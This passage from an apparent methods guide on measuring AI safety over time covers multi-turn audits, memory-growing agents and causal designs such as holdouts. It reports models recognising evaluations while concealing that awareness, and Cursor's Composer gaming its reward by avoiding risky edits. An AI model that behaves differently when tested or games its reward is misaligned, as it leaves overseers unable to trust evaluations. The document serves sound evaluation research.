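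Newer models seem to recognise more tests, and they don't always mention it. *Evaluation Awareness*, by the think tank IAPS, reports the UK AI Security Institute's results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The model correctly identified tests 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. An evaluator who counted only open statements would conclude that awareness had fallen. How much a model discloses also depends on the test. According to the model's system card, quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, the testing company Apollo Research found that an early version of Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested so often that Apollo's preliminary tests provided little evidence. Apollo Research (2026) expects more capable models to be better at concealing their awareness.

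Evaluators can't easily tell how much of a measured improvement comes from a model's awareness that it is being tested. According to Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, training against scheming reduced covert actions by OpenAI's o3 from 13% to 0.4% of test runs, while statements about being tested rose from 2.3% to 4.5%. An increase of about two percentage points can't by itself explain a fall of more than twelve, but awareness that the model didn't express could have risen more. The site also reports that when Anthropic suppressed the internal signal for being tested in Claude Sonnet 4.5, measured misalignment rose from 0% to between 1% and 9%. This suggests that awareness had been improving the model's behaviour, although interfering with internal signals can have other effects too.

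At every release, an evaluator can measure how often the new model recognises the probes by mixing completed probe conversations with real or realistic ones and asking the new model, in a fresh session, which are tests. An older model's answers would only show whether that model recognises the probes. If the share of probes recognised rises while the failure rate falls, the probes alone can't show that the system has become safer. The evaluator can check the trend against replayed conversations or sampled traffic. If misbehaviour halves on the probes but stays the same in real conversations, awareness of being tested is one possible reason, and the evaluator should report the rate from real conversations as the estimate of what users experience.

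## Measuring change within conversations and in systems that learn

Most of the measurements so far judge one reply at a time. Replay, for example, generates a single new reply per conversation, so it can't show how the conversation would have continued. But a chatbot can start well and get worse over an hour, and an assistant with a memory can behave differently in June than in March even though nobody has changed the model. To measure these changes, the evaluator has to follow whole conversations, or the same assistant over months.

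### Choosing the unit

| Unit | What a rate per unit shows | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Reply | How often the system writes something bad | Whether the bad replies go to many people or to a few |
| Conversation | How many conversations contain a bad reply | How early it came, and how many more followed |
| User over several months | How many people meet the problem | That heavy users have more chances to meet it |
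| Agent run | How many tasks involve a harmful action | That long tasks contain more steps |
| Whole deployment | What one installation does, with all its users and stored data | How much installations differ, since each is one observation |

Suppose two chatbots each hold 20 conversations of 20 replies, and 5% of each chatbot's replies are bad. The first gives one bad reply in every conversation, while the second gives all 20 in the same conversation. The share of conversations containing a bad reply is then 100% for the first and 5% for the second. Which chatbot is worse depends on the harm. A single reply containing instructions for a weapon is enough to do damage, whereas encouraging a delusion probably takes many replies.

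Two systems can also match on both counts but differ in timing. A chatbot that urges a distressed user to seek help in its first four replies and then stops has the same average as one that does so only in its last four.

The unit used to calculate uncertainty should be large enough that separate units don't influence each other. Replies within a conversation influence each other because each one becomes part of the input for the next. An agent's tasks also influence each other if it keeps a memory between them, so a hundred tasks by one copy of the agent provide much less information than one task by each of a hundred copies.

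### Recording and plotting behaviour by turn

The grader should score every reply using only the conversation up to that point, so that a bad ending doesn't affect the scores for earlier replies. The basic chart shows the average score at each turn and, underneath, the number of conversations that reached that turn.

Averaging scores across conversations can produce a pattern that no single conversation followed. If scores drop sharply, but at different turns in different conversations, the average declines smoothly. A grid with one row per conversation and one column per turn, shaded by score, shows whether the individual declines were sudden or gradual.

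Comparing two systems separately at each of 20 turns also raises the risk of false findings. A safer method is to reduce each conversation to one number, such as the average score for turns 11–20 minus the average for turns 1–10, and compare the two systems on that number.

When the first failure matters most, the evaluator can calculate the hazard at each turn, which is the share of conversations that fail at that turn among those that reached it without failing. Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026) did this in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* with a version of the marshmallow test. At each of 20 steps, an agent could take a small reward, which ended the run, or wait for a larger one. Across 84,540 runs with eight model families, agents took the small reward about 17% of the time, and roughly a third of those did so at the start. A score based only on the final outcome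 would have treated a failure at the first step the same as one at the nineteenth.

To compare conditions, Bogdanov and colleagues modelled the hazard h at step t as

ln(h ÷ (1 − h)) = αₜ + the effects of the conditions

where αₜ is the baseline risk at that step. An evaluator could add a term for each release of a chatbot and see whether it raised the risk. Eating a marshmallow early isn't a safety failure, but the method works for any first event. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026) applies it to the first unsafe reply in dialogues of up to ten turns, and *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) to the point at which a model under pressure abandons a correct answer.

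### Conversations that end early

Real conversations vary in length, and the ones that continue are not a random sample. Suppose that people ask ordinary questions in 800 of 1,000 conversations, and 1% of the replies are bad at every turn. In the other 200, people are in distress, and 5% of the replies are bad at every turn. The overall rate at turn 1 is 1.8%. Only 40 of the ordinary conversations reach turn 20, compared with 160 of the distressed ones, so the overall rate at that turn is 4.2%. On a chart of the overall rate, the system would appear to get worse as conversations go on, although its behaviour hasn't changed in either group.

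A simple check is to look at the first turn of the 200 conversations that lasted 20 turns. The rate there was already 4.2%, so the whole rise comes from which users stayed. The bias can also make the system look better than it is, if people leave after a bad reply.

Medical researchers who follow old people for years lose some readings because people die and others because people drop out. *Methods for handling longitudinal outcome processes truncated by dropout and death* (Wen, Muniz Terrera and Seaman, 2017) uses a study of Swedish twins aged 80 or over, in which 24% of the lung-function readings were missing because of death and 27% because of dropout. People who drop out still have a lung function, though nobody measures it, while people who have died have none. A conversation that the user has finished is like a death, because there is no next reply. A conversation that disappears from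 the records because the user switched off logging is like a dropout.

Following Wen and colleagues, a chart of behaviour at turn 20 could show any of three quantities:

- **Among conversations that reach turn 20.** This is what people still talking at that point experience.
- **By final length.** This compares early and late turns of the same conversations, as in the check above.
- **If every conversation had reached turn 20.** This requires guessing at replies that never existed, and Wen and colleagues consider it generally inappropriate when many of the missing values are due to death.

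The evaluator can correct for dropouts by weighting the remaining conversations. If half of the distressed users switch off logging, each distressed conversation still in the records counts twice. This works only if distressed users' decisions to switch off logging don't depend on the replies that went unrecorded. If people switch off logging just as the conversation turns disturbing, weighting can't recover what happened next.

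The usual estimate of the time to a first failure is the Kaplan–Meier curve. If n conversations reach a turn without a bad reply and d of them get their first one there, the share surviving that turn is 1 − d/n. Multiplying these shares gives S(t), the probability of getting through t turns without a bad reply:

S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × … × (1 − dₜ/nₜ)

| Turn | Reached without a bad reply | First bad reply here | Ended here without one | S |
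|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 20 | 480 | 98.0% |
| 2 | 500 | 15 | 285 | 95.1% |
| 3 | 200 | 10 | 190 | 90.3% |

By the third turn, users had received a bad reply in 4.5% of these conversations, but the curve gives 9.7% because it estimates what would have happened if every conversation had lasted three turns. It assumes that the conversations that ended earlier would have gone like those that continued. This assumption fails when there is a mixture of ordinary and distressed users, so the evaluator should then draw a separate curve for each group.

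### An audit of ChatGPT over 20 turns

Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, followed whole conversations in the real product, which few audits do. In October 2025, they tested ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5, both on the ChatGPT website and through the endpoint that OpenAI offers for reproducing the website's behaviour. They took 14 opening messages from the SpiralBench benchmark, on subjects such as mania, conspiracy theories and machine consciousness. They ran one 20-turn conversation from each opening message in each of the four combinations of model and access method, producing 56 conversations and 1,120 replies.

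Another model, Kimi K2, played a trusting user who was willing to be led into delusions. For the website tests, research assistants copied every message across by hand. Two research assistants and GPT-5 then graded each reply for four harmful and four helpful behaviours, rating the strength of each instance from 1 to 3. The table shows the human graders' average total per reply, with standard errors in brackets.

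| Behaviour | 4o, product | 4o, endpoint | 5, product | 5, endpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All harmful | 7.40 (1.33) | 12.70 (1.48) | 2.26 (0.42) | 1.95 (0.65) |
| Reinforcing delusions | 3.57 (0.71) | 6.59 (0.84) | 1.06 (0.25) | 1.02 (0.40) |
| Sycophancy | 1.66 (0.25) | 1.98 (0.45) | 0.78 (0.17) | 0.77 (0.26) |
| All helpful | 2.39 (0.72) | 0.29 (0.07) | 3.22 (0.66) | 5.05 (0.80) |
| Referring the user to help | 0.81 (0.37) | 0.02 (0.01) | 0.85 (0.27) | 1.50 (0.44) |

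ChatGPT-4o behaved much worse through the endpoint than in the product. The difference in harmful behaviour is 5.3 points, with a standard error of about 2.0 if the two sets of conversations are treated as independent, so chance is an unlikely explanation. For ChatGPT-5 the difference is only 0.3 points, with a standard error of 0.8. The minimum detectable change is about 2.2 points, roughly the size of the scores themselves, so this result doesn't show that the product and endpoint behave alike.

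Several parts of the product could explain the gap for ChatGPT-4o, including its system prompt and filters. Routing could also contribute, since OpenAI had announced that it might send sensitive conversations from GPT-4o to GPT-5 or a reasoning model, and Kirgis and colleagues found no indication that the endpoint does this. One research assistant remarked that a 4o conversation on the website read more like GPT-5, which routing would explain, but this is a single remark.

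**Agreement between graders.** The two human graders' scores for individual replies had a correlation of only 0.41. The correlation was 0.68 for referrals to help but 0.09 for harmful advice, so the harmful-advice scores are close to useless on their own. Graders often disagreed about whether a passage was harmful advice, escalation or reinforcing a delusion. Adding the categories together removes some of this disagreement, and the correlation for the harmful and helpful totals was 0.52. Each human agreed more with GPT-5 than with the other human, and the main results were the same whichever grader Kirgis and colleagues used.

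On the website, the two models referred users to help about equally often overall, but at different points in the conversation. ChatGPT-4o did so most around turn 4 and less as the conversation went on. ChatGPT-5 did so less at the start and most near the end, when the simulated user had usually become more deluded. One research assistant described a conversation in which ChatGPT-4o recommended professional help in the first five turns, before the conversation began to escalate rapidly around turn 7.

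The length of the test affects other comparisons too. The two models on the website reinforced delusions about equally in the first few turns and diverged sharply in the second half, so a five-turn test would have missed most of the difference between them. It would also have exaggerated the gap between 4o's endpoint and its product, which was widest at the start and had closed by about turn 15.

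The curves are uncertain because each point averages 14 replies. The standard error for 4o's referrals is nearly half the average, which suggests most of the referrals came from a few conversations. Comparing the first and second halves of each conversation would be a fairer test of the change in timing than comparing where the curves peak.

Kirgis and colleagues also compared their endpoint results with SpiralBench's own run from mid-August, using the same 14 openings and only GPT-5's grades. In August, ChatGPT-5 showed about ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour. By October the balance had reversed by a similar factor. Kaplan cites this reversal, but its size depends on the grader, since the human graders' October scores give a ratio of helpful to harmful behaviour of only 2.6 to 1. ChatGPT-4o's results barely changed between the two dates, so a change in the grader or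 the simulated user is unlikely to have caused the reversal.

A more likely cause is OpenAI's 3 October update to ChatGPT's default model, which sharply cut failures on its hard mental-health conversations. The endpoint, gpt-5-chat-latest, points to whichever version of GPT-5 ChatGPT is using. OpenAI described the update publicly on 27 October, but its API *Changelog* has no entry for this endpoint between August and mid-November. The reversal was therefore probably a deliberate improvement that outsiders could not date at the time. The audit took place in early October, so the exact time of each conversation matters, because any that ran before the update tested a different model.

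A sample this small can support large differences, such as the 5.1-point drop (standard error 1.4) in harmful behaviour from ChatGPT-4o to ChatGPT-5 on the website. It can't support a ranking on the rarer behaviours or an estimate of how often users meet them. The openings were chosen to be provocative. The simulated user was told never to end the conversation, which avoids early endings but produces some odd transcripts. In one, the user reports riding in an ambulance and arriving at hospital while still typing, and ChatGPT-5 plays along.

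The audit also had no null test. Because the simulated user reacts to every reply, a chance difference at turn 2 can grow into a very different conversation by turn 20. Running each opening twice in the same setting would show how much of the variation comes from such chance differences.

### Agents whose memory grows

Kirgis and colleagues used temporary chats, so ChatGPT could not draw on earlier conversations, as many real assistants do. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) distinguishes memory from continual learning. A system with memory stores text and adds some of it to later prompts, while its weights stay fixed. In continual learning, the weights change with use. An operator can delete a harmful document from memory, but nobody can reliably remove one harmful lesson from the weights.

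A chart of misbehaviour over time is, by itself, a poor way to study the effect of memory. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) had an email assistant work through 1,867 messages from one mailbox at Enron, an energy company nearing collapse. Violations increased, but they also increased for an assistant with no memory, because the emails were becoming more sensitive.

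To isolate the effect of memory, they rebuilt the assistant's memory from the first 200 messages, then the first 400, and so on. At each stage they gave it the same 40 requests in read-only mode, so that the test left no trace in the memory. They also gave each request to the same model without a memory. They counted a violation as caused by memory if it occurred only in the version with memory and they could trace its content to something stored. For example, an assistant at a medical practice might include one patient's history in a reply to another patient.

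On two invented streams of about 4,000 messages, the rate of such violations rose to 30–50% for memory systems that search widely through old material. It stayed flat, often at 10–20%, for a system that used only recent messages. Most of the rise remained when the researchers shuffled the messages, so the accumulated material mattered more than its order. The researchers had picked requests that caused trouble in a pilot run, so these rates don't represent ordinary use.

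The grader also overcounted violations. When people checked 161 violations that it had attributed to memory, they confirmed only 81. Al-Tawaha and colleagues argue that such errors raise the whole curve equally and can't create a trend. Their audit casts some doubt on this, since the grader wrongly flagged 4.5% of safe replies written without memory and 16.5% of those written with it. The rate of false flags may therefore also vary with how much is in the memory, which could create a trend.

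A second experiment avoids the problem because it needs no grader. The researchers planted unique strings as passwords in a coding agent's files and searched its output for them. As they filled the agent's memory with up to 20,000 tokens of harmless work, leaks became more common in all seven combinations of model and agent software. The individual rates are rough because there were only 20 test tasks. GPT-5.4 levelled off at 10%, or two tasks, on one platform and reached 30% on another.

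Memory can also make an agent more likely to carry out harmful requests. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let agents store lessons from harmless web tasks and then gave them harmful tasks. In the control condition, extra instructions of the same length replaced the stored lessons.

| Harmful web tasks carried out | No stored lessons | With stored lessons | Same length, no lessons |
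|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

The control rules out the longer prompt as the main cause. Zhao and colleagues attribute the effect to the lessons describing how to finish a task but never when to refuse one. Storing some refusals as well made the agents safer but also made them refuse more harmless requests, so a test battery for such agents needs both harmful and harmless requests.

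Routine maintenance can change an agent's memory too. In *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026) replaced the underlying model after 30 sessions and compared each agent with a twin that kept the old model. Systems that store the original text lost almost nothing. In one system that keeps rewriting its notes, the agent switched from Claude Haiku 4.5 to the newer Haiku 5.5 had lost 64 percentage points more of its stored facts than its twin by session 50. The study measured reliability, but a lost fact could also be a user's allergy or an instruction never to contact someone. Agents also did worse when a task depended on a stored fact without mentioning it than when they were asked for the fact directly, so the probes should be tasks.

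### Testing copies of a system that learns

When an assistant has a separate memory for each user, there is no single system to retest, so the evaluator has to sample versions of the assistant as well as test questions. The evaluator should draw users at random, copy each one's memory, run the questions on the copy and then delete it. Nothing from the test should enter the live system.

For a fixed number of answers, more copies are usually better than more questions per copy. If K copies each give n answers, the standard error is roughly

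SE = √(B² ÷ K + W² ÷ (K × n))

where B is the standard deviation between copies and W the standard deviation of answers within one. Suppose B is 10 points and W is 30. Twenty copies with 100 answers each give a standard error of 2.3 points, and 200 copies with ten answers each give 1.0, although both designs use 2,000 answers. The evaluator should also report the spread, since an average of 2% could mean that every copy fails occasionally or that a few fail constantly.

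The record for each answer needs to include the memory's size and a hash of its contents. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) adds each stored item's source, the tasks that may use it, its expiry date and whether it has been deleted, because routine clean-ups can change these details as well as the text. Outsiders can't copy the memory a system holds about another user, but they can open several test accounts, give each one a scripted history and compare them with empty accounts.

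Archiving a user's assistant memory lets the evaluator separate the effects of model updates from the effects of new memories. Running today's model on a memory saved in March shows how the model update changed that user's assistant. Running the March model on today's memory, if that model is still available, shows how the new memories changed it.

With continual learning, even the model's weights change during deployment. In January 2026, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative considered this some way off for the leading systems, but the coding company Cursor already does something close to it. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe how Cursor collects users' reactions to its model Composer, adjusts the weights, runs a set of tests and releases the new version, as often as every five hours. The weights stay fixed between releases, so evaluators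 can test each checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) like any other model.

Composer also shows how such learning can change behaviour. Part of its training reward depended on the code it edited, and it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, since it wasn't penalised for code it hadn't written. The share of replies containing an edit fell steeply until monitoring caught the problem and Cursor changed the reward. Counting replies with edits was enough to reveal the problem, without judging whether individual questions were reasonable.

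With 144 releases in a 30-day month, a loss of 0.05 percentage points in the refusal rate at each release would add up to 7.2 points, so the evaluator should keep an old checkpoint and test the newest one against it. The evaluator must also keep probes out of the user data used for each update.

Retests of a system that learns from use are better scheduled by the number of tasks completed than by date, because one user's assistant may store more in a day than another's does in a year. In Zhao and colleagues' household tests, repeated every 20 tasks, agents became less safe soon after they began storing lessons and did not recover. A monthly test could have missed the entire decline. Testing after 20, 40, 80 tasks and so on, doubling each time, covers the early period closely and needs only seven tests to reach 1,280 tasks, compared with 64 when testing every 20 tasks. For a model whose weights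 change, tests could instead be scheduled by the number of training updates or the amount of user data used in them.

Some events, such as a new underlying model or a bulk rewrite of stored memories, should prompt a test regardless of the count. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative also suggests retesting whenever a model has moved more than a set distance from the state in which it was evaluated, though nobody has established what distance is safe. A maximum interval between tests is still useful for assistants that learn little, because their users and the software around them change.

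## Separating the effect of an intervention from other change

An operator that adds a safeguard or replaces a model usually wants to know how much this changed the system's behaviour. The effect of an intervention is the difference between the measured rate of misbehaviour and the rate that the same measurement would have given on the same dates without the intervention. Statisticians call the second rate the counterfactual. Nobody can observe it, so the evaluator has to estimate it, for example from users who still have the old version or from measurements taken before the intervention.

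### Why before-and-after comparison fails

The easiest estimate of the counterfactual is last month's rate, but this is right only if the rate would otherwise have stayed the same. OpenAI's data suggest that it often wouldn't have. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* compared how much misbehaviour rates varied while one GPT-5-series model was in use with how much they changed from one model to the next. The median variation within a deployment was larger than the median change between adjacent deployments, so for a typical kind of misbehaviour, a shift after a release is weak evidence that the release caused it. Above the 75th percentile, the changes between deployments were larger, so the largest shifts did tend to come with new models.

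Williams and colleagues caution that OpenAI updated system prompts and made other adjustments during each deployment. These smaller interventions may therefore have caused some of the variation within a deployment. Chance probably contributes too. The GPT-5 sample has about 200,000 conversations from nearly 14 weeks, or under 15,000 a week. At GPT-5's rate of 11.4 hateful replies per 100,000, that is one or two cases a week. If the weekly figures come from this sample, they would vary noticeably even if nothing changed. A before-and-after comparison counts all of this variation as an effect of the new model.

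### A random holdout

In a holdout, the operator keeps a randomly chosen share of users on the old configuration while everyone else moves to the new one. Both groups use the system in the same weeks, so a news event, a school holiday or an unnoticed server change affects both. Let r₀ and r₁ be the rates of bad replies on the old and new versions, and n₀ and n₁ the numbers of replies graded. For rare behaviour,

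effect = r₁ − r₀, with SE = √(r₁ ÷ n₁ + r₀ ÷ n₀)

If an evaluator grades 235,000 replies in each group and finds rates of 20 per 100,000 on the old version and 10 per 100,000 on the new, the estimated effect is −10 per 100,000, with a standard error of 3.6. Precision depends on the number of replies graded, so the holdout can be a small share of users. If a system writes 10 million replies a week, a 2.4% holdout produces enough replies in one week.

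The formula assumes that chance alone decides who is in which group and that neither group influences the other. It also assumes that replies are independent, so it matters whether an operator randomises replies, conversations or users. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026) changed one worrying chatbot message in each of a set of conversations and simulated how they continued with and without the change. The two versions still differed over the next five exchanges, and the difference did not shrink significantly. If an operator randomised single replies, many of the old model's replies would follow replies from the new model, and the two groups would look more alike than they should. Randomising whole conversations avoids this, but if the system remembers users between conversations, the operator needs to randomise by user. The standard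 error then has to be calculated with each conversation or user as one unit.

Evaluators should analyse all users in the group they were randomly assigned to, even those who switch versions or leave. Suppose a new filter wrongly blocks so many harmless requests that ordinary users give up, while determined misusers stay. The proportion of bad replies would rise because there would be fewer good ones, even though the filter might have prevented some harm. Evaluators can detect this by reporting the number of bad replies per assigned user alongside the proportion of replies that are bad.

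A holdout measures the combined effect of everything that differs between the two groups, so it can't separate the effects of several changes released together. Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, randomly gave 1,893 people one of three versions of an image generator and asked them to reproduce a picture in at least ten tries. People with OpenAI's DALL-E 3 scored 0.0164 higher on a measure of similarity to the target than people with the older DALL-E 2. In a third group, another model silently rewrote each prompt before DALL-E 3 received it, and the advantage over DALL-E 2 was only 0.0069. Comparing only the DALL-E 2 group with the third group would have shown a small improvement, but not that the rewriting had cancelled more than half of the gain from the new model. An operator who releases a new model and a new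 system prompt together can separate their effects by using four groups, one for each combination of old and new model and prompt.

The two groups can also influence each other, which is called spillover. Suppose 20 in 100,000 replies are harmful in each half of a system's users, and a new filter cuts this to 10 in one half. Some of the people it blocks try again from a second account in the holdout, the half without the filter, which raises the rate there to 24. Comparing the two halves gives a fall of 58%, from 24 to 10. The true fall is 50%, because the rate goes from 20 to 10 once every account has the filter.

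Spillover can be large in practice. *SERP Interference Network and Its Applications in Search Advertising* (2025) reports that earlier tests, which split a retailer's products into two groups, had greatly overstated the effect of changes. A test that assigned whole clusters of related products to one group or the other gave a result consistent with the gain seen after the full rollout. For an AI assistant, a natural cluster is a company or a shared workspace, where colleagues exchange prompts and agents edit the same files. Assigning whole clusters makes estimates less precise, because if users within a company behave alike, 200 companies with 500 users each may provide little more information than 200 independent users.

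A holdout withholds a safeguard that probably works from some users, and the evaluator can estimate how much harm this does. In the example with 235,000 replies per group, the holdout users receive about 24 harmful replies that the new version would have prevented. That may be acceptable in order to find out whether the safeguard works if the replies are rude, but not if they encourage suicide.

A holdout is easiest to justify when the operator doesn't know whether the safeguard helps. Safeguards can themselves do harm, for instance by cutting off a conversation with someone in distress. Whoever approves the experiment should see the expected number of extra harmful replies, and the operator should fix the holdout's size and end date beforehand. For the most serious harms, the operator can give everyone the new version and run the old one in the background, without sending its replies to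 anyone. The operator can then measure the safeguard's effect on individual replies without exposing users to the old version, but can't see how conversations with the old version would have continued.

### Staged rollouts and difference-in-differences

Many operators release a change in stages anyway, for example country by country. If they draw the order at random, the countries still waiting act as a holdout and nobody waits longer than planned. Usually the order isn't random, and the first countries may have had different rates from the start. Difference-in-differences deals with this by comparing changes instead of levels. If A is the group that gets the safeguard and B the group still waiting,

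effect = (A after − A before) − (B after − B before)

If the rate falls from 40 to 28 per 100,000 in A and from 38 to 34 in B over the same weeks, the estimated effect is the change in A minus the change in B, which is −12 − (−4) = −8 per 100,000.

The method assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the safeguard both rates would have changed by the same amount. Baker, Callaway and colleagues (2025) stress in *Difference-in-Differences Designs* that nobody can test this directly, because it concerns what would have happened without the safeguard. They also assume that the intervention has no effect before it starts. If a company announces in June that a strict filter will arrive in July, some users may rush to make the forbidden requests in June, making the "before" reading too high. The intervention then effectively begins with the announcement.

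The assumption is least plausible when the operator chooses the rollout order based on the rates. A company that sends a safeguard first to the country with the worst recent figures has probably picked one whose figures were about to improve anyway. Plotting both groups over the preceding months can show whether their trends had already diverged, which would be a warning. According to *Valid Inference when Testing Violations of Parallel Trends for Difference-in-Differences* (2025), some versions of the assumption are partly testable when groups receive the intervention at different times, but not when all the treated groups receive it at once.

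Even when the calculation is correct, the estimated effect of an intervention depends on how the evaluator averages. Baker and colleagues compare death rates in US counties whose states expanded Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes) in 2014 with rates in counties whose states did not. When counties are weighted by population, deaths per 100,000 adults rose by 3.7 with the expansion and by 6.3 without it, so the estimated effect is −2.6. When counties are weighted equally, the estimate is +0.1. The first estimate is for the average adult and the second for the average county, and neither differs from zero at the 5% level. Someone evaluating a chatbot should decide before seeing the results whether to estimate the effect for the average message, user or country.

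The result also depends on whether change is measured in absolute or proportional terms. Suppose the rate per 100,000 falls from 40 to 30 in the country with the safeguard and from 20 to 15 in the country without it. The difference-in-differences is −5 per 100,000. But both rates fell by a quarter, so if the two countries would have changed by the same proportion without the safeguard, it had no effect. Choosing countries with similar starting rates makes the two calculations agree more closely.

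When a safeguard rolls out in waves, comparing countries can hide its effect. Suppose a safeguard works gradually and lowers a country's rate by 4 per 100,000 in each month after it arrives. Country A gets it in January and Country B in March. During March both rates fall by 4, so the safeguard appears to have no effect in B when B is compared with A. Researchers have traditionally analysed such data with a regression that includes comparisons like this in its average, and Baker and colleagues warn that the result can even have the wrong sign. They recommend estimating simple two-group comparisons first and then averaging them. Here, the evaluator would compare B only with countries that don't yet have the safeguard.

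*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025) studied open-source software projects that had adopted the AI coding tool Cursor at different times. It used an estimator designed for staggered adoption and matched adopters with similar projects that had not adopted the tool. The analysis becomes harder if an operator later withdraws a change, because the change may have lasting effects. For example, an assistant that stored notes under a withdrawn model isn't the same as one that never ran it. *Supplemental Appendix for Difference-in-Differences Designs* (Baker, Callaway and colleagues, 2025) treats interventions that switch on and off as a separate case.

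More traffic doesn't make up for a small number of groups. If one country gets the safeguard and another doesn't, a local scandal that dominates conversations in one of them looks exactly like an effect of the safeguard, even with millions of messages.

### Crossing old and new models with old and new conversations

If all users switched to the new model on the same day, no group remains on the old model for comparison. An evaluator who can still run the old model can replay conversations from before and after the switch through both models. Comparing the four combinations separates a change in the model from a change in what people ask.

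In this example, ordinary requests make up 90% of a system's traffic and fail 10 times per 100,000. Sensitive requests make up the other 10% and fail 200 times per 100,000. The overall failure rate is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 200, or 29 per 100,000. An update then halves both failure rates, while the share of sensitive requests rises to 20%. The overall rate becomes 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 100, or 24 per 100,000.

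| Failures per 100,000 | Old traffic (10% sensitive) | New traffic (20% sensitive) |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 29 | 48 |
| New model | 14.5 | 24 |

The raw failure rate fell by 17%, from 29 to 24. With traffic held constant, the update cut failures by 50%, from 29 to 14.5 on the old traffic and from 48 to 24 on the new traffic. The before-and-after comparison therefore understates the percentage reduction by about two thirds.

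The fall of 5 points is harder to divide between the model and the traffic, because each one's share depends on which change the evaluator makes first in the calculation.

| Order of calculation | Due to the model | Due to the traffic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model first, then traffic | −14.5 | +9.5 | −5 |
| Traffic first, then model | −24 | +19 | −5 |
| Average of the two | −19.25 | +14.25 | −5 |

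Halving the failure rates removes more failures when there are more sensitive requests, so counting the traffic change first attributes a larger reduction to the model. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) describes a similar split from economics, the Oaxaca–Blinder method of 1973, which divides a gap between two groups into a part due to differences in their make-up and a part due to different outcomes for similar cases.

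Averaging over all possible orders gives the Shapley value, a measure from game theory. *Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2022) uses it to explain changes in a model's performance. If the grader has changed too, there are three factors, six orders and eight combinations to measure, and each further factor doubles the number of combinations. The paper's method estimates combinations that were not measured by reweighting existing data, which works only if the old data contain every kind of case found in the new. For example, reweighting old traffic cannot reproduce requests that nobody made before a new tool was added.

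The average is useful when someone needs a single set of figures that adds up, but for most purposes the individual comparisons are clearer. The update would have cut failures from 29 to 14.5 if people had kept asking the same things. In the traffic the system actually has, it cut them from 48 to 24, which is the comparison an operator needs when deciding whether to keep the update.

OpenAI's replay figures seem to cover three of the four combinations of model and conversations for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. When Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.1's conversations, GPT-5.1 produced disallowed sexual content at a rate of 56.2 per 100,000 and GPT-5.2 at a rate of 37.8. GPT-5.2's rate on its own conversations was 100.3. If the model is changed first and the conversations second, the new model accounts for a fall of 18.4 and the new conversations for a rise of 62.5. Calculating the effects in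 the other order would require replaying GPT-5.2's conversations with GPT-5.1. The real rate rose from 53.0 to 88.7. GPT-5.2 may have behaved better than GPT-5.1 in the same conversations, which could explain why both the forecast and the hard prompts wrongly predicted a fall.

These figures need some caution because the two GPT-5.2 runs may have used different versions of the simulation. More generally, openings from GPT-5.2's conversations contain its own earlier replies, so the crossed design can count effects of the model as changes in traffic. This would happen if, for example, the model was more willing to start an erotic story and users then asked for more. Repeating the analysis on first messages alone removes the earlier replies, but people may still choose what to ask a model based on what they know about it.

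All four combinations should come from replay, so that the simulation's errors don't look like an effect of the model or the traffic. This works as long as the simulation distorts both models' behaviour equally.

People change how they use a system when the system changes, and Jahani and colleagues used a crossed design to measure this. Participants didn't know which image model they had, yet those with DALL-E 3 wrote prompts that were 24% longer than those of the group with the older model. The researchers later ran both groups' prompts on both models at the same time, so that changes in the models between runs could not affect the comparison. The older model's group's prompts gained 0.0084 in similarity when run on DALL-E 3. Switching to the DALL-E 3 group's prompts added another 0.0079, so the paper attributes about half of the improvement to the model and half to users adapting.

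The half-and-half split holds only when the model change is counted first. On the old model, the new prompts scored just 0.0020 higher than the old ones, which could be chance. Counting the prompt change first therefore attributes about 12% of the improvement to users and 88% to the model. Averaging the two orders attributes about 30% to users and 70% to the model. The longer prompts helped only when the model could use the detail.

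Adaptation often weakens a safeguard, because people who want forbidden help learn which wordings get through. Replaying old conversations misses this and may make the safeguard look more effective than it will be after a few months. Comparison with a random holdout captures adaptation, because users in each group respond to the version they have. Plotting the difference between the groups by week since the switch shows whether the effect is wearing off.

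### Interrupted time series

Sometimes the evaluator has no comparison group and no access to the old model, only a series of readings before and after a known date. An interrupted time series estimates the counterfactual by extending the earlier trend. Let T be the number of weeks since the intervention, negative for earlier weeks, and let X be 0 before it and 1 after it. The expected reading is

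Y = β₀ + β₁T + β₂X + β₃TX

Here β₁ is the weekly trend before the intervention, β₂ is the jump at the intervention and β₃ is the change in the trend. Some guides count T from the start of the study, but *The performance of interrupted time series designs* advises centring it on the intervention. Without centring, β₂ does not measure the jump on that date if the trend also changes.

The regression avoids mistaking an existing trend for the effect of a fix. Suppose a rate starts at 40 per 100,000 and falls by 1 every week for 20 weeks, and a fix with no effect is introduced after week 10. The average is 35.5 before the fix and 25.5 after it, so a before-and-after comparison shows a fall of 28%, but in the regression, β₂ and β₃ are both zero.

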